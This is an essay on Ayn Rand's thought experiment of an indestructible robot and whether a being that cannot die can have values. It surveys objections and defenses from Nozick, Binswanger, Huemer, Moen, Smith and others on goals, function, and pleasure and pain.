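# Ayn Rand's indestructible robot and whether an invulnerable being can have values

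## Rand's robot and the argument it illustrates

Ayn Rand's indestructible robot is a thought experiment about what it takes for anything to matter to a being. Rand (1905–1982), a Russian-born American novelist and philosopher, introduced it in *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961). She asks her audience to picture "an immortal, indestructible robot, an entity which moves and acts", but which nothing can affect, change, damage or destroy. She holds that the robot "would have nothing to gain or to lose", that no event could be good or bad for it, and that it "could have no interests and no goals". Rand uses the robot to support the general claim that only a being that faces life or death can value anything.

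Rand became internationally famous for *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). By 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand*, her readers were devoted enough for her to form a philosophical movement with the psychologist Nathaniel Branden. Her philosophy, which she called Objectivism, treats reason as the only guide to knowledge and action, makes a person's own happiness his highest moral purpose, and defends laissez-faire capitalism on that basis.

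Rand delivered the essay on February 9, 1961, at a University of Wisconsin symposium in Madison called "Ethics in Our Time". It first appeared in print in her collection *The Virtue of Selfishness* (1964). The argument that the robot illustrates comes from a long speech by John Galt, the hero of her earlier novel *Atlas Shrugged*. According to the Ayn Rand Institute's overview of *Objectivism*, she called the speech the "briefest summary" of her philosophy. In the lecture, she quotes the passage where Galt ties value to life, then adds the robot in her own voice to make the point "fully clear".

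### Rand's terms

Rand thinks moral philosophers have wrongly started by asking which values people should hold, instead of first asking whether people need values at all, and why. The robot is her example of a being that would not need them.

Rand defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". Galt's wording in the novel, as the Ayn Rand Institute prints it, is "gain and keep". The later "and/or" more clearly includes things an agent already has and acts only to keep, such as its health. The definition describes what agents actually pursue, good or bad. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (2012), Ole Martin Moen points out that Rand also uses the word in a normative sense, for what an agent ought to pursue, and that she regards this sense as a development of the descriptive one. In both senses, a value is a value to someone and for something.

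Rand does not define "alternative" in the essay, but her use of the word requires two or more possible outcomes and an agent whose action affects which one occurs. A boulder that may or may not roll downhill faces no alternative in this sense, because nothing it does affects whether it rolls. David Kelley, an Objectivist philosopher whom Moen quotes, spells out the further condition that the valuer must gain something from success and lose something from failure.

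Goal-directed action is, roughly, action for the sake of a result, as opposed to action that merely has results. Rand applies the phrase even to an amoeba taking in food and to the circulation of the blood. She explains in a footnote that, for automatic functions like these, she means only that the actions by their nature result in the organism's staying alive. She does not mean that they are "purposive", a word she reserves for conscious beings, or that insentient nature has purposes. This avoids crediting amoebas with intentions. It also makes life part of the meaning of "goal-directed" wherever no mind is present, so the term by definition excludes any mindless thing that isn't alive.

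An ultimate value is the end to which all of an agent's other goals are means, and the standard for judging them. Moen's example is prosperity. People want it largely for food and clothes, they want those to avoid hunger and cold, and they avoid hunger and cold to stay healthy. Rand agrees with Aristotle that such a chain has to end somewhere, since means that led only to further means would lead to nothing. She holds that every organism's ultimate value is its own life. In her view, life can fill this role because it is a process that continues only as long as the organism keeps acting, and this activity both sustains its life and is partly what its life consists of.

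### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A value presupposes a valuer, and an alternative that the valuer's action can affect.
2. The fundamental alternative is existence or non-existence.
3. Only living things face that alternative.
4. So only living things can have values.

The third premise looks false at first sight, since houses burn down and statues break. Rand's answer is that matter "changes its forms, but it cannot cease to exist". The burnt house survives as ash and smoke, and in any case it did nothing to keep itself standing. Life, by contrast, is "a process of self-sustaining and self-generated action". If an amoeba stops assimilating food, or a man's heart stops, the chemical elements remain and the life is gone. Whether an organism exists therefore depends on what it does. (Whether a breakable machine could be in the same position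 is one of the main disputes about the premise.)

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone. The first premise requires only that an agent face some alternative, and agents face many besides life and death, such as being warm or cold, being praised or ignored, and winning or losing at chess. Rand needs a further premise, that these lesser alternatives matter to an agent only because they bear, closely or remotely, on the fundamental alternative of life or death. She supports it with her doctrine of ultimate value, which holds that lesser goals lose their point once the final end is gone. Michael Huemer also had to supply implicit premises when he set out her reasoning in numbered steps in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*.

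Rand's robot example addresses this gap. The robot can move and act, but it doesn't face the fundamental alternative of life or death. If lesser alternatives mattered independently of that one, some of them should matter to the robot, which can presumably still stand in the sun or in the shade. Rand expects her audience to see that it would have no reason to prefer either.

### What she stipulates and what she concludes

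It helps to keep the description of the robot apart from the verdict on it. Besides the fact that the robot moves and acts, Rand stipulates that:

- nothing can destroy it;
- nothing can damage or injure it;
- nothing can change it in any respect;
- nothing can affect it at all.

She concludes that:

- it has no values, because it has nothing to gain or lose;
- it has no interests, because nothing could serve or threaten its welfare;
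- it has no goals.

Some of the stipulations are much stronger than others. An invulnerable being, one that nothing can damage or destroy, might still learn French, forget it, or get wet. Rand's robot could not, because it cannot be "changed in any respect." Taken literally, that phrase would even rule out movement, which changes a thing's position, so she presumably means changes in the robot's condition. The numbered argument requires only the first stipulation, that the robot cannot cease to exist. Rand adds the others without comment, and a reader who finds her verdict obvious may be responding to them.

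The last of the three conclusions is the most surprising. Most people would grant that nothing can hurt an indestructible machine, but it is harder to accept that the machine could not act for any purpose, since the thought experiment stipulates that it acts.

### How the concept "value" forms

The passage is weak as a deductive proof, since Rand describes a being and then more or less asserts that it would have no values. Objectivists generally read it instead as an aid to seeing what the concept "value" depends on. That reading draws on Rand's theory of concepts, which Moen explains in some detail.

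Rand holds that all knowledge ultimately rests on perception, and that concepts are tools for grouping the things people perceive by their similarities. Someone forms "furniture" from "chair", "table" and "sofa", and forms those from objects he has seen. Anyone who uses a concept should be able to retrace the steps to its perceptual base, in their logical order if not the historical one. A person who cannot do so is using what Rand calls a floating abstraction. Moen compares this person to a six-year-old who says "mortgage" and may even put the word in the right place in a sentence, but does not grasp what it refers to.

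Moen then retraces the steps that lead to the concept "value". People see someone go to bed in order to sleep, or lift a cup in order to drink. The person's goal is a value, and the person is a valuer. These concepts also fit a cat chasing a mouse and the mouse running away, but not rivers or windows. An observer who compares such cases will notice that only living things value anything. He can also see why they need to, because a cat that gives up hunting will starve. On this account, "value" depends on "life" as "library" depends on "book".

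Rand thinks that separating value from life commits the fallacy of the stolen concept, which is using a concept while denying an earlier concept on which its meaning depends. Moen's main example of this separation is the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody were there to enjoy it. Rand would reply that Moore calls the world good while leaving out anyone for whom it could be good. Speaking of the robot's values would be the same mistake. This explains her odd remark that to speak of value apart from life is "worse than a contradiction in terms". The ideas combined in a contradiction each mean something, but she thinks the word "value" loses its meaning when it is separated from life.

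Harry Binswanger, a long-time associate of Rand, stated this reading most directly in a 1977 letter to Robert Nozick, a philosopher who had criticized her argument. Check Your Premises, the blog of the Ayn Rand Society, later published the letter. Binswanger supposes that the indestructible robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it goes. Since both result from what it does, he asks what would make the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect. The designers' intentions do not count, since those are the designers' own goals. For a heart, at least part of the answer is that circulating the blood benefits the organism's life and the sound of the heartbeat does not. Binswanger argues that without some reference to life and death, nobody could distinguish a goal from a mere effect, and so nobody could form the concept of a value.

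This makes the critic's job harder. Describing an indestructible robot that seems to have goals is no longer enough, because the Objectivist will ask what "goal" means in the description. But Rand now has to show that how people acquire a concept determines how far it applies afterwards, even though these are separate questions.

Her account of where the concept starts also differs a little from Moen's. In the essay, she says that human beings first become aware of good and evil through bodily pleasure and pain. She treats pleasure as a sign that the organism is on the right course for survival and pain as a warning that it is not. As evidence, she cites the rare children born unable to feel pain, who she says do not live long because a small cut can become a fatal infection without their noticing. Her theory treats feeling as secondary to life, and a robot that could suffer but not die would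 put that order of priority in doubt.

### Peikoff's version

Rand discussed the robot in a single paragraph. Leonard Peikoff, her student and associate, treated it more fully in *Objectivism: The Philosophy of Ayn Rand* (1991), which grew out of a 1976 lecture course that Rand had endorsed as the only authorized presentation of her system. In the section "'Life' as the Essential Root of 'Value'", he begins by locating the key to ethics in the concept "value", specifically in its "existential basis and cognitive context". This opening fits the view that the robot illustrates how a concept arises.

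Eyal Mozes (1993), in his review *OPAR, Chapter Seven*, called Rand's paragraph "brief, very sketchy and abstract" and praised Peikoff for making it concrete. Peikoff goes through the categories of things that people value, argues that none of them could be a value to an indestructible robot, and infers that the value of each to people depends on what they need to survive. Food and medicine are easy cases, because the robot can neither starve nor fall ill. Friendship and music are harder, because their connection with survival is much less clear, and the strength of the inference depends on how well it handles such cases.

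Peikoff also reaches a stronger conclusion than Rand does in her paragraph. The robot discussion ends on page 211 of the book. A page guide to his *Advanced Seminars on Objectivism* (2016), lectures from the summers of 1990 and 1991, pairs that page with the sentence "Only self-preservation can be an ultimate goal."

Moen accepts that life makes values possible, that living both consists in valuing and depends on it, and that values exist only in relation to living agents. But he argues that these claims are compatible with an ultimate value other than life, such as happiness. People sometimes pursue things that harm their lives, as in suicide, and the fact that an agent has two options does not show which one it ought to choose. Rand gets from the facts about life to what an agent ought to do through a choice to live. Someone who makes that choice needs a code of values to carry it out.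 For someone who does not, she writes, "nature will take its course".

Ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to act in his own interest, requires a further step, and Mozes, who admires Rand's ethics, calls it "highly derivative". Neera Badhwar concedes in Cato Unbound's *Yes, We Can Get Along* (2010) that egoism does not follow from the fact that living things face existence or non-existence. Rand has to add premises about human nature, reason as the human means of survival, and virtue, and the robot example supports none of them.

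## Whether having a goal requires a life to lose

In 1971 the philosopher Robert Nozick, soon to be famous for his libertarian book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, published "On the Randian Argument" in *The Personalist*. He thought Rand "an interesting thinker, worthy of attention", but he could not find a version of her argument that worked, and he invited anyone who had one to supply it. According to Check Your Premises, the paper prompted a series of further articles.

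Nozick's main objection to the robot case is that it assumes what it is meant to show. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2015), a hostile summary, reports that he asks whether a machine could be programmed to value states of affairs that do not affect it. Suppose a machine works to keep a river clean. Whether the river stays clean depends on what the machine does, so the machine faces an alternative in the sense Rand's first premise requires, even if nothing in the river ever affects the machine. Rand can rule out such a goal only by assuming that every goal ultimately concerns the agent's own condition, but she introduced the robot to persuade people who doubt that assumption.

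Nozick also asks why the robot could not read *Atlas Shrugged*, become convinced by its arguments and act for Objectivist values. The robot could not do this as Rand describes it, because nothing can change it and learning from a book is a change. But her argument requires only that the robot cannot cease to exist, and being indestructible does not obviously prevent it from following an argument.

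Another objection, from Nozick, is that if life is valuable because there could be no values without it, then being mortal and destructible must be valuable too, since Rand thinks values also depend on that. This would be awkward for Rand if she inferred the value of life from the principle that whatever values depend on is itself valuable, but Binswanger denies that she does. On his reading, nothing, including life, is morally valuable independently of a person's choice, and the choice to live comes before morality.

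### Binswanger's reply

In August 1977 Binswanger wrote Nozick a letter, which Check Your Premises prints in full. When he got no answer he telephoned, and Nozick said the letter was in a big pile of papers and he might never get to it. In the letter, Binswanger first objects to Nozick's method of demanding a "knock-down deductive argument", which he doubts any basic philosophical principle has ever had. He compares the demand to fairy tales in which a genie grants each wish in a form the wisher did not intend. He argues that no wording can close every loophole and that science-fiction counterexamples can defeat any position. The complaint is awkward here because Rand introduced the science fiction herself, though it may be fair about much philosophy.

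His positive argument has four steps.

1. A value is something that an agent acts to gain or keep, where the action is goal-directed.
2. Action toward a goal, unlike action that merely has effects, implies that the agent has something at stake in the outcome.
3. The fundamental thing at stake, which includes all the others, is the agent's life.
4. So a value is something that an organism acts to gain or keep in response to its survival needs.

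The problem is that "at stake" has two senses. In the thin sense, an agent has something at stake if its action may succeed or fail. The second step is then plausible, but the river-cleaning machine also meets this condition. In the richer sense, the agent must stand to be better or worse off. The third step needs this sense, but the second step is then no longer obvious, because it would mean that nobody can pursue a goal without standing to benefit from it.

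Binswanger defends the second step with the example of a robot that piles up stones and leaves footprints. He contrasts the robot with the beating heart, an example from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, and quotes Michael Simon's claim in *The Matter of Life* that an account of a function must mention some need that the effect satisfies. The body needs its blood to circulate but doesn't need the sound of the heartbeat. An indestructible robot needs nothing, so neither its piles nor its footprints can satisfy a need as circulation does for the body.

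This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if need alone can distinguish goals from side effects. The only other criterion Binswanger considers in connection with the robot is its designers' intentions.

He has two answers to Nozick's question about the robot reader. The first is a joke with a point, that one of the arguments the robot would accept is the argument that it cannot have values. The second is that whatever it did after reading the book would not be goal-directed, since the outcome "makes no difference to it". Its behavior might change in response to the new input, though Binswanger says he doesn't know why it would. But "makes no difference to it" has the same two meanings as "at stake". If the phrase means that the outcome cannot affect the robot's survival, it is true by stipulation and Nozick can agree. If it means that the robot would be indifferent to the outcome,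 that is the point in dispute. (Binswanger adds that the robot feels no pleasure or pain, which raises the separate issue of whether an indestructible being could.)

The letter also argues against using desire to decide what counts as a value. Binswanger holds that a person desires something because he has already judged it valuable, so calling it a value because he desires it is circular. His own later work makes this hard to maintain. Members of an online discussion group on Objectivism went through his book chapter by chapter in the mid-1990s, and Radcliffe (1994), in *Analysis of Purposeful Action*, reports that the book defines an action as purposeful when it is conscious and caused by the agent's desire for results he expects from it. The definition does not mention survival. Radcliffe's example is a believer who refuses to wear cotton-polyester because he thinks the Bible forbids it.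 His beliefs and desires make saving his soul his purpose and a limited wardrobe a side effect. Binswanger also allows that dogs act on desires without having any concepts, so not every desire can come from a prior judgment of the kind he describes in people.

### The same stones under other accounts

Philosophers and scientists have proposed several other ways to tell a goal from a mere effect. One is to look at how an agent guides its behavior. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an early paper in what became cybernetics, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow called behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that the wording was vague. Later accounts in this tradition require that the agent represent the final condition and correct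 its own errors.

Suppose Binswanger's robot stores a picture of a finished pile, compares it with what its camera shows, and moves stones until the two match. If someone kicks the pile over, the robot rebuilds it. If someone rakes away the footprints, the robot carries on as before. This difference between the piles and the footprints does not depend on the robot needing anything or risking death. It does depend on the robot taking in information, which Rand's robot cannot do because nothing can affect it. Her robot may therefore lack goals because it has no feedback. If so, the example does not support the claim that goals depend on mortality.

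An Objectivist could reply that this account attributes goals too readily, since a thermostat also corrects errors and nobody thinks it cares about the temperature. It is also unclear which condition is the robot's goal. If someone taped a photograph of a finished pile over the camera, the robot would stop work, so perhaps its goal was the right image rather than the stones. The footprints are not the goal on either reading. Enright's *Goal-Causation* (1995) criticizes Binswanger from within the Objectivist discussion group and treats varied means to a constant end as characteristic of living action. Her example is a plant that changes direction to grow around a rock and reach the sun. She thinks machines generally take a direct route to their ends, but a robot that rebuilds its pile from whatever stones it can find would behave much like her plant.

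A different approach explains functions by their history. Larry Wright argued in "Functions" (1973) that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), tied functions to copying. On her account, roughly, the function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that helps explain why organisms kept producing hearts. Earlier hearts also made sounds, but the sounds do not explain why there are hearts now.

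This approach can also separate the piles from the footprints. Suppose the piles dam a stream that drives an automatic workshop, and the workshop copies the robots nearby. After many rounds there are many stone-piling robots, and they exist because earlier robots piled stones. The footprints played no part. None of these robots ever dies, but selection requires only that some types leave more copies than others, and death is only one way for that to happen.

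Binswanger's theory of non-conscious goals belongs to this family. As Enright quotes it, a non-conscious action is teleological (directed to a goal) if its mechanism results from "the survival benefit that past instances of the goal have provided the organism". This is very close to Wright's theory, but it adds the restriction that the past effects must have helped the organism to survive. The history already distinguishes pumping from heart sounds without that restriction, so Binswanger needs some independent reason for it, and the stones are not one.

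Historical accounts also have a weakness, which Enright identifies in Binswanger's version. If an action has a goal only because similar actions succeeded before, the first organism to act in a new and useful way had no goal in doing so. Likewise, a single robot assembled yesterday would have no goals, even if it kept rebuilding its pile. Rand would welcome that conclusion, but it doesn't depend on the robot being indestructible, because a fragile robot assembled yesterday would lack goals for the same reason.

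The easiest way to distinguish the piles from the footprints is by the designer's intentions. If the engineers wanted piles, the robot is for making piles. Binswanger is right to set this aside, because a clock is for telling the time but does not therefore have goals. Still, an engineer may have given the robot a target that it now uses to guide and correct its own movements. That target can still be the robot's own, just as people's desires can be their own even though many come from evolution and their parents.

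Binswanger has allies outside Objectivism. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, contrasts accounts based on selection with an "organisational" account of a living thing's internal teleology. On the organizational account, a part's function is what it contributes to keeping the whole system going, including the part itself. A heart has a function in this sense because it supplies blood to the body that maintains it. The piles contribute nothing to a robot that needs no maintenance, so an organizational theorist would say that they have no such function. This is a respectable theory of what hearts do, but its existence doesn't rule out the other accounts.

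Binswanger is therefore wrong that a goal can be distinguished from an effect only by reference to life and death. He could make a weaker claim, that error correction yields only a target and selection only a function, and that neither is a value *to* the robot. This claim is reasonable and fits Rand's insistence that a value is always a value to someone and for something. But by making it, he would be conceding that the robot could have goals, which Rand denied.

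### Houses, computers and storm clouds

Rand's argument also needs the premise that only living things face the alternative of existence or non-existence. Huemer considers five things she might mean by this and argues that the premise is false on every reading. One of his counterexamples is a house he saw destroyed by fire, since a house isn't alive but can still stop existing. If Rand answers that the matter of the house survives, Huemer replies that the matter of a dead animal survives too.

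The better Objectivist reply is that an organism stays in existence only by acting to satisfy its needs. Binswanger calls this the conditionality of life in *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* (1990), and writes that inanimate objects, by contrast, "can ordinarily remain in existence in a state of total, inert passivity". This answers the example of the house, whose continued existence doesn't depend on anything it does.

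It deals less well with Huemer's computer. Huemer may destroy the computer if it keeps malfunctioning, so its continued existence depends partly on what it does. An Objectivist can point out that the computer survives only because its working well pleases its owner, whereas an animal's breathing and eating directly maintain the animal. That difference is real, but it means that Rand's premise has to be about how a thing's action preserves it, which the phrase "existence or non-existence" doesn't specify. Huemer adds that the contrast with passive objects is one of degree, because an idle computer will eventually fall apart and an animal can survive for a short time without acting.

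The storm cloud is the hardest of Huemer's cases. A cloud can rain itself out of existence, and it lasts only as long as it keeps absorbing water vapor. Huemer thinks it absurd to conclude that continued existence is good for the cloud. He might have made the case stronger by adding that a thunderstorm's activity helps sustain it, since the heat released as its vapor condenses helps drive the updraft that brings in more moist air.

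Rand would reply that life is *self-generated* action. Huemer says he does not know what this means, because the internal state of any object, together with its surroundings, determines what it does. Binswanger gives the phrase more content. According to Enright, he finds three elements in every non-conscious action of an organism: a fuel, a "directive mechanism" that controls how the organism uses the fuel, and a stimulus that triggers the process. A rock rolling downhill has nothing like this. A storm has a fuel of sorts, but no obvious part of it directs the fuel's use, so Binswanger has some grounds for excluding it. But a robotic lawnmower that drives back to its charger when its battery runs low has all three elements, so they do not exclude machines.

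Machines are also the subject of the objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Real robots, unlike Rand's, can suffer damage from internal as well as external events, and damage means that they perform their functions badly or not at all. The entry concludes that they can "quite straightforwardly" have values. In another version of the entry, which Check Your Premises quotes, the point is that robots can come to ruin through "their own actions or inactions", which is very nearly Rand's own description of living things. The entry suggests a repair. Rand could say that the values of anything with a function depend on what it needs in order to function well, and that the function of living things is to survive. This would preserve much of her ethics, but she would have to give up the claim that only living things have values. (Moen, for his part, doubts that a robot has values merely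 because it must act to avoid destruction.)

In his remaining objection, Huemer accepts that living things are special but denies that they are organized to survive. Natural selection favors traits that produce more copies of an organism's genes. If organisms have any ultimate value in this sense, he argues, it is copying genes. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver, spawn and die, which makes little sense as self-preservation.

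Binswanger tries to answer this by widening the idea of survival. Thomas (1995), in *Goal-Causation and Natural Selection*, explains that Binswanger counts an action as selected for survival if the organism's own past actions kept it alive to repeat them, or if its ancestors' actions helped them reproduce and so contributed to its existence. Thomas is sympathetic and grants that greater reproductive success always shows up as the existence of individual offspring. But he finds aging hard to fit in, since it seems to trade one generation's survival for the next's. He supposes that aging evolved to reduce competition with the young. Most biologists doubt that and think selection weakens late in life, but on either view selection does not maximize an individual's lifespan.

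The widened definition connects the salmon's behavior with its offspring's survival, but Rand's ethics requires the agent's *own* life to be the ultimate value. Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same biology, arguing that kin selection and similar processes broaden what is of value to an organism to include other organisms.

### Where the concept comes from

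An Objectivist can still object that all these counterexamples depend on a misuse of the word "goal". People form the concept of a goal from living things, and on this view applying it to a robot cuts it off from what gave it meaning. The obvious response is that a concept can apply to more than the things it was formed from. People formed the concept of flight from birds and insects, and it also applies to aircraft.

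Rand can answer that her rule about retracing concepts concerns their logical order, not their history. Moen compares this to the concept "library", which nobody could explain without mentioning books, although the word now also covers collections of films and software. The test is then whether someone can explain what a goal is without mentioning life. An account based on targets and error correction passes, and so does Wright's.

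Binswanger's own history of the concept also counts against the restriction. In his book he says that teleological concepts come from people's experience of their own conscious purposes. Early peoples applied them to everything, including rivers and storms, and gradually withdrew them as they learned how these things differed from themselves. Plants and bodily organs are then the difficult case, since they act without consciousness. According to Minto (1994), in *Alternative Positions on Vegatative Action*, Binswanger starts by asking how conscious action is caused, then compares it with the unconscious processes of organisms and looks for a common property that would justify classing the two together.

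Consciousness was present in all the original cases, and Binswanger drops it, so he can't appeal to those cases alone to show that life must be kept as a requirement. He needs to show that only living things can have the common property. According to Khawaja (1995), in *BBTC, Chapter 5*, Binswanger settles on "value-significance", which he analyzes in terms of needs, and needs in terms of the requirements of survival. Khawaja finds the approach plausible but not strictly valid, and asks how good the evidence is for the premises that reduce values to needs and needs to survival. Someone who compared human action with the stone-piling robot might find a different common property, such as a stored target that guides corrections, and could extend the concept by the same method.

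Moen suggests in a footnote that someone could use Rand's method to argue that the concepts "good" and "bad" come from the experience of enjoyment and suffering rather than from biology. On that view, an indestructible robot could have values if it could feel enjoyment or suffering.

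## Whether a conscious being that cannot die could have values

Rand never says whether her robot is conscious. The word "robot" suggests a machine that feels nothing, so a reader may agree that nothing matters to it without thinking about death. *The Happy Robot*, a 1998 post to an internet mailing list, notes that Rand chose an indestructible robot rather than an organism. Her verdict would be much less obvious for an indestructible dog or woman.

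Huemer complains that the scenario is "under-described in all the important respects", so he considers different versions of it. He agrees that a robot that isn't conscious would have no values, but this suggests only that value depends on consciousness. That conclusion conflicts with Rand's view that plants and amoebas act for values too. Huemer also agrees that a conscious robot would have no values if it had no feelings, desires or moral beliefs, but the reason seems to be that it lacks them. If the robot does have feelings, desires or moral beliefs, he sees no reason to deny that it values whatever makes it happy, whatever it wants, or whatever it believes to be good.

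He then offers what he considers a better thought experiment, about an immortal robot that loves several people and has close friendships with them. It has a passion for classical music, often acts on its desire for philosophical knowledge, and believes that socialism is a great evil and democratic capitalism is good. Huemer thinks it would be absurd to say that nothing could be good or bad for this robot. He might have added that its friends, if they are ordinary people, will die, so the robot still has a great deal to lose.

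### Change, damage and death

Rand could reply that Huemer's music lover is not her robot, because nothing can affect her robot. Huemer accepts this but thinks it does not help her argument. Perceiving an object requires interacting with it, so a being that nothing can affect cannot perceive anything. On Rand's own theory, a being aware of nothing is not conscious, so the robot would be unconscious. Huemer also argues that Rand should not need to stipulate that the robot cannot be changed, since her argument requires only that it cannot be destroyed. He grants that a completely unchangeable thing may well have no values, but that would connect value with change, and many things can change without being able to die.

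In a 2012 comment on Stephan Kinsella's blog post *Rand's Immortal Robot and "Values"*, Steven Swenson makes better use of the clause. He argues that even people who pursue art or self-esteem want a change in their own minds. If the robot can gain nothing in its outer or inner world, it has no reason to pursue anything, however intelligent it is. A symphony could not please it, because becoming pleased is a change.

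This argument is a strong defense of Rand's exact wording, but it relies on the robot being unchangeable, not on its being unable to die. It also assumes that people want only changes in themselves. Parrish (2004), in *Review of Viable Values*, gives the example of a man who takes out life insurance because he wants his family to have money after his death, an outcome he will never experience.

A being that cannot die can still be damaged. Hicks (1992), in *Would Immortality Be Worth It?*, agrees with Rand that a being that cannot die under any circumstances could have no values. He reasons that "nothing can harm it", so nothing could be bad for it, and that there is nothing it has to do, so nothing could be good for it either. Prometheus is a counterexample. In the Greek myth he is immortal, but every day an eagle eats his liver, which grows back overnight, and this certainly seems to harm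 him.

An Objectivist could answer that losing a liver is bad for people because it kills them, and that it doesn't kill Prometheus. That is true, but it doesn't address the pain he feels.

### Moen's robots

Moen argues that being destructible is neither sufficient nor necessary for having values. He first imagines a robot that can avoid destruction by acting in certain ways but feels nothing. He thinks it has no reason to save itself. Its actions are only "moving stuff around", and its life is the sum of those movements.

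Moen's other robot can never go out of existence, but it has the full range of human emotions. If its house burned down, it would be very sad. Moen thinks the robot plainly has a reason not to burn the house down, and that the house is a value to it.

With ordinary people and the usual picture of Rand's robot added, there are four combinations:

| | Feels nothing | Feels happiness and suffering |
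|---|---|---|
| **Destructible** | No reason to act, even to save itself | Reasons to act, as people have |
| **Indestructible** | No reason to act (Rand's robot, as most readers picture it) | A reason not to burn down its house |

On Moen's view, whether a being can have values depends on whether it can feel, not on whether it can die. This would explain why Rand's example seems convincing even if her explanation is wrong.

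Rand would dispute the top left corner, which includes plants as well as unfeeling robots. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Moen is asking whether the robot has a *reason* to act, and Rand defines value without mentioning reasons. But she wants her theory to establish what people ought to do, so she has to explain where reasons come from, and the example of plants doesn't help explain that.

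Moen's example of the burning house also has a weakness. Rand holds that emotions result automatically from a person's value judgments. If she is right, the robot is sad about the house because it already values the house, and its sadness can't explain how it came to have values. Moen accepts much of this account, noting that supporters of Barack Obama and of Mitt Romney felt differently about the 2012 election result because they had judged the candidates differently. Huemer objects that children's enjoyment of ice cream does not come from a belief that eating it is good. In any case, physical pain is a better test than grief over a house, because Rand holds that bodily pleasure and pain are automatic and do not depend on judgment.

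### Pain that threatens nothing

Moen offers such a test. A patient about to have surgery can buy an anesthetic for five dollars. Without it the operation will be excruciating, but the result will be the same because the nurses will strap him down and the surgeon will wear earplugs. Moen also stipulates that the patient will have no psychological problems afterwards. The case isolates pain by keeping everything else that matters to survival fixed, and it still seems obvious that he should buy the anesthetic.

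Huemer uses surgery to make a similar point against Rand's idea that pain signals harm to an organism. A patient who knows that the operation will improve his health knows that the signal is false. If pain were bad only as a warning, he should be able to ignore it, as people ignore a smoke alarm when they know that burnt toast set it off.

In the letter to Nozick published in Check Your Premises, Binswanger writes that there is no "spare time" where life is concerned, because anything that does not help a person survive uses up energy and resources that could have helped. By that standard, Moen's patient should keep the five dollars, which I doubt many Objectivists would accept.

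They would more likely object that agony during surgery does affect the body, despite Moen's stipulation. That may be so, but a patient asks for an anesthetic without first finding out whether it does.

Moen next considers cases in which living longer means suffering more. A prisoner who will be executed tomorrow can choose between lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. If longer survival were what mattered, he should choose crucifixion. In a more ordinary case, a patient has two good years left. A medicine would add two or three months, but it would cost 75 percent of his salary and make him constantly nauseous. Moen thinks he may reasonably refuse it.

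Objectivists can agree with Moen about both choices. Binswanger told Nozick that Rand never speaks of the "prolongation" of life, and her standard is survival "qua man", meaning the kind of life proper to a rational being. Moen quotes a 1936 letter in which Rand calls swift annihilation preferable to "a living death". He objects that she cannot explain this preference. On her theory, "proper" gets its meaning from "value", which gets its meaning from "life", so she has no independent standard for ranking some lives above others.

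But everyone in these cases is mortal, so they show only that feelings can matter to a mortal being when its survival is not affected. An Objectivist can still say that a being whose survival was never in question would have no feelings at all.

### Whether pleasure and pain depend on life

In the letter, Binswanger writes in passing that the robot feels no pleasure or pain, because feeling them would violate the conditions of the example, and in any case both are "life-based".

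The argument behind this remark is that animals feel pain because it helped their ancestors avoid injury. A burn hurts, for example, because heat destroys flesh. If nothing can damage a being, pain would serve no purpose as a warning, and no process of selection would have given it the capacity to feel pain. It is also unclear what would make one of its internal states a pain rather than a harmless hum in its circuits. This is the problem of the stones and the footprints applied to feelings. On this view, anyone who describes an indestructible robot in pain commits the fallacy of the stolen concept.

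Moen replies that a feeling can still exist without a purpose. He agrees that sentience evolved because it promotes life and reproduction. He says that if everyone suddenly became indestructible, sentience would gradually disappear to the extent that it used resources needed for reproduction.

Moen could have made more use of that example. Withering takes generations, so a woman who became indestructible one night would presumably still find her bath too hot the next morning and have a reason to add cold water. She inherited her capacity for discomfort from a long line of mortal ancestors, but she no longer faces the alternative of life or death herself. Even if her values are left over from her mortal past, as an Objectivist could say, she has them without facing that alternative, which Rand denied was possible.

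A robot that was indestructible from the start is a harder case, because it has no such past. Moen's reply shows that the lack of a purpose does not rule out feelings, but it doesn't show that such a robot could have them. Whether it could depends on what pain is. If a state counts as pain only because its function is to signal damage, the Objectivist is right, at least about bodily pain. Huemer thinks pain is simply a bad sensation. He argues that animals and small children feel it without any idea of how a body should function.

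Phantom limb pain gives his view some support. An amputee can feel severe pain in a hand that no longer exists. The Objectivist will call this a malfunction, and a malfunction does presuppose a function. But the pain is no easier to bear because there is no hand to be injured. It seems to be bad for the amputee because of how it feels, and if so, a being without the function could in principle have the same bad feeling.

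*What is Morality Good For?* (2000), a review from the Atlas Society, an Objectivist organization, also criticizes Rand's link between feeling and survival. It ranks her account of how happiness relates to life among the least well supported parts of her theory, because the account rests on "armchair speculation" about biology.

### Tara Smith's defense

That review is of *Viable Values* (2000), in which Tara Smith, a philosopher at the University of Texas, defends Rand's account at book length. Khawaja explains her main argument in *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values* (2000), a talk to the Ayn Rand Society. The argument starts from needs, which are conditions that an agent has to satisfy by acting, with a reward for success and adverse consequences for failure. For example, people need food, and they need knowledge to get it. Smith argues that needs exist because a living thing continues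 to exist only if it keeps acting in ways that suit its nature. Khawaja calls life "a kind of second-order need", which explains why all the other needs exist and why anyone is under pressure to meet them.

The argument is about explanation, and he warns against the common misreading that reduces it to the claim that the dead cannot value anything. Smith could therefore grant that an immortal robot might have whims and still deny that it would *need* anything. This fits Rand's opening question about why people need values, since a being that will continue to exist whatever it does has no obvious use for a code of values.

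But suffering is also an adverse consequence. If an indestructible robot could feel pain, standing in a fire would hurt it, and it would have to move to make the pain stop. That meets the definition of a need, even though the robot cannot die. Smith explains why mortal beings have the needs they do, but to exclude the robot's need she has to assume that a being with no life at stake cannot suffer. Her defense therefore depends on the same claim about feeling as Binswanger's.

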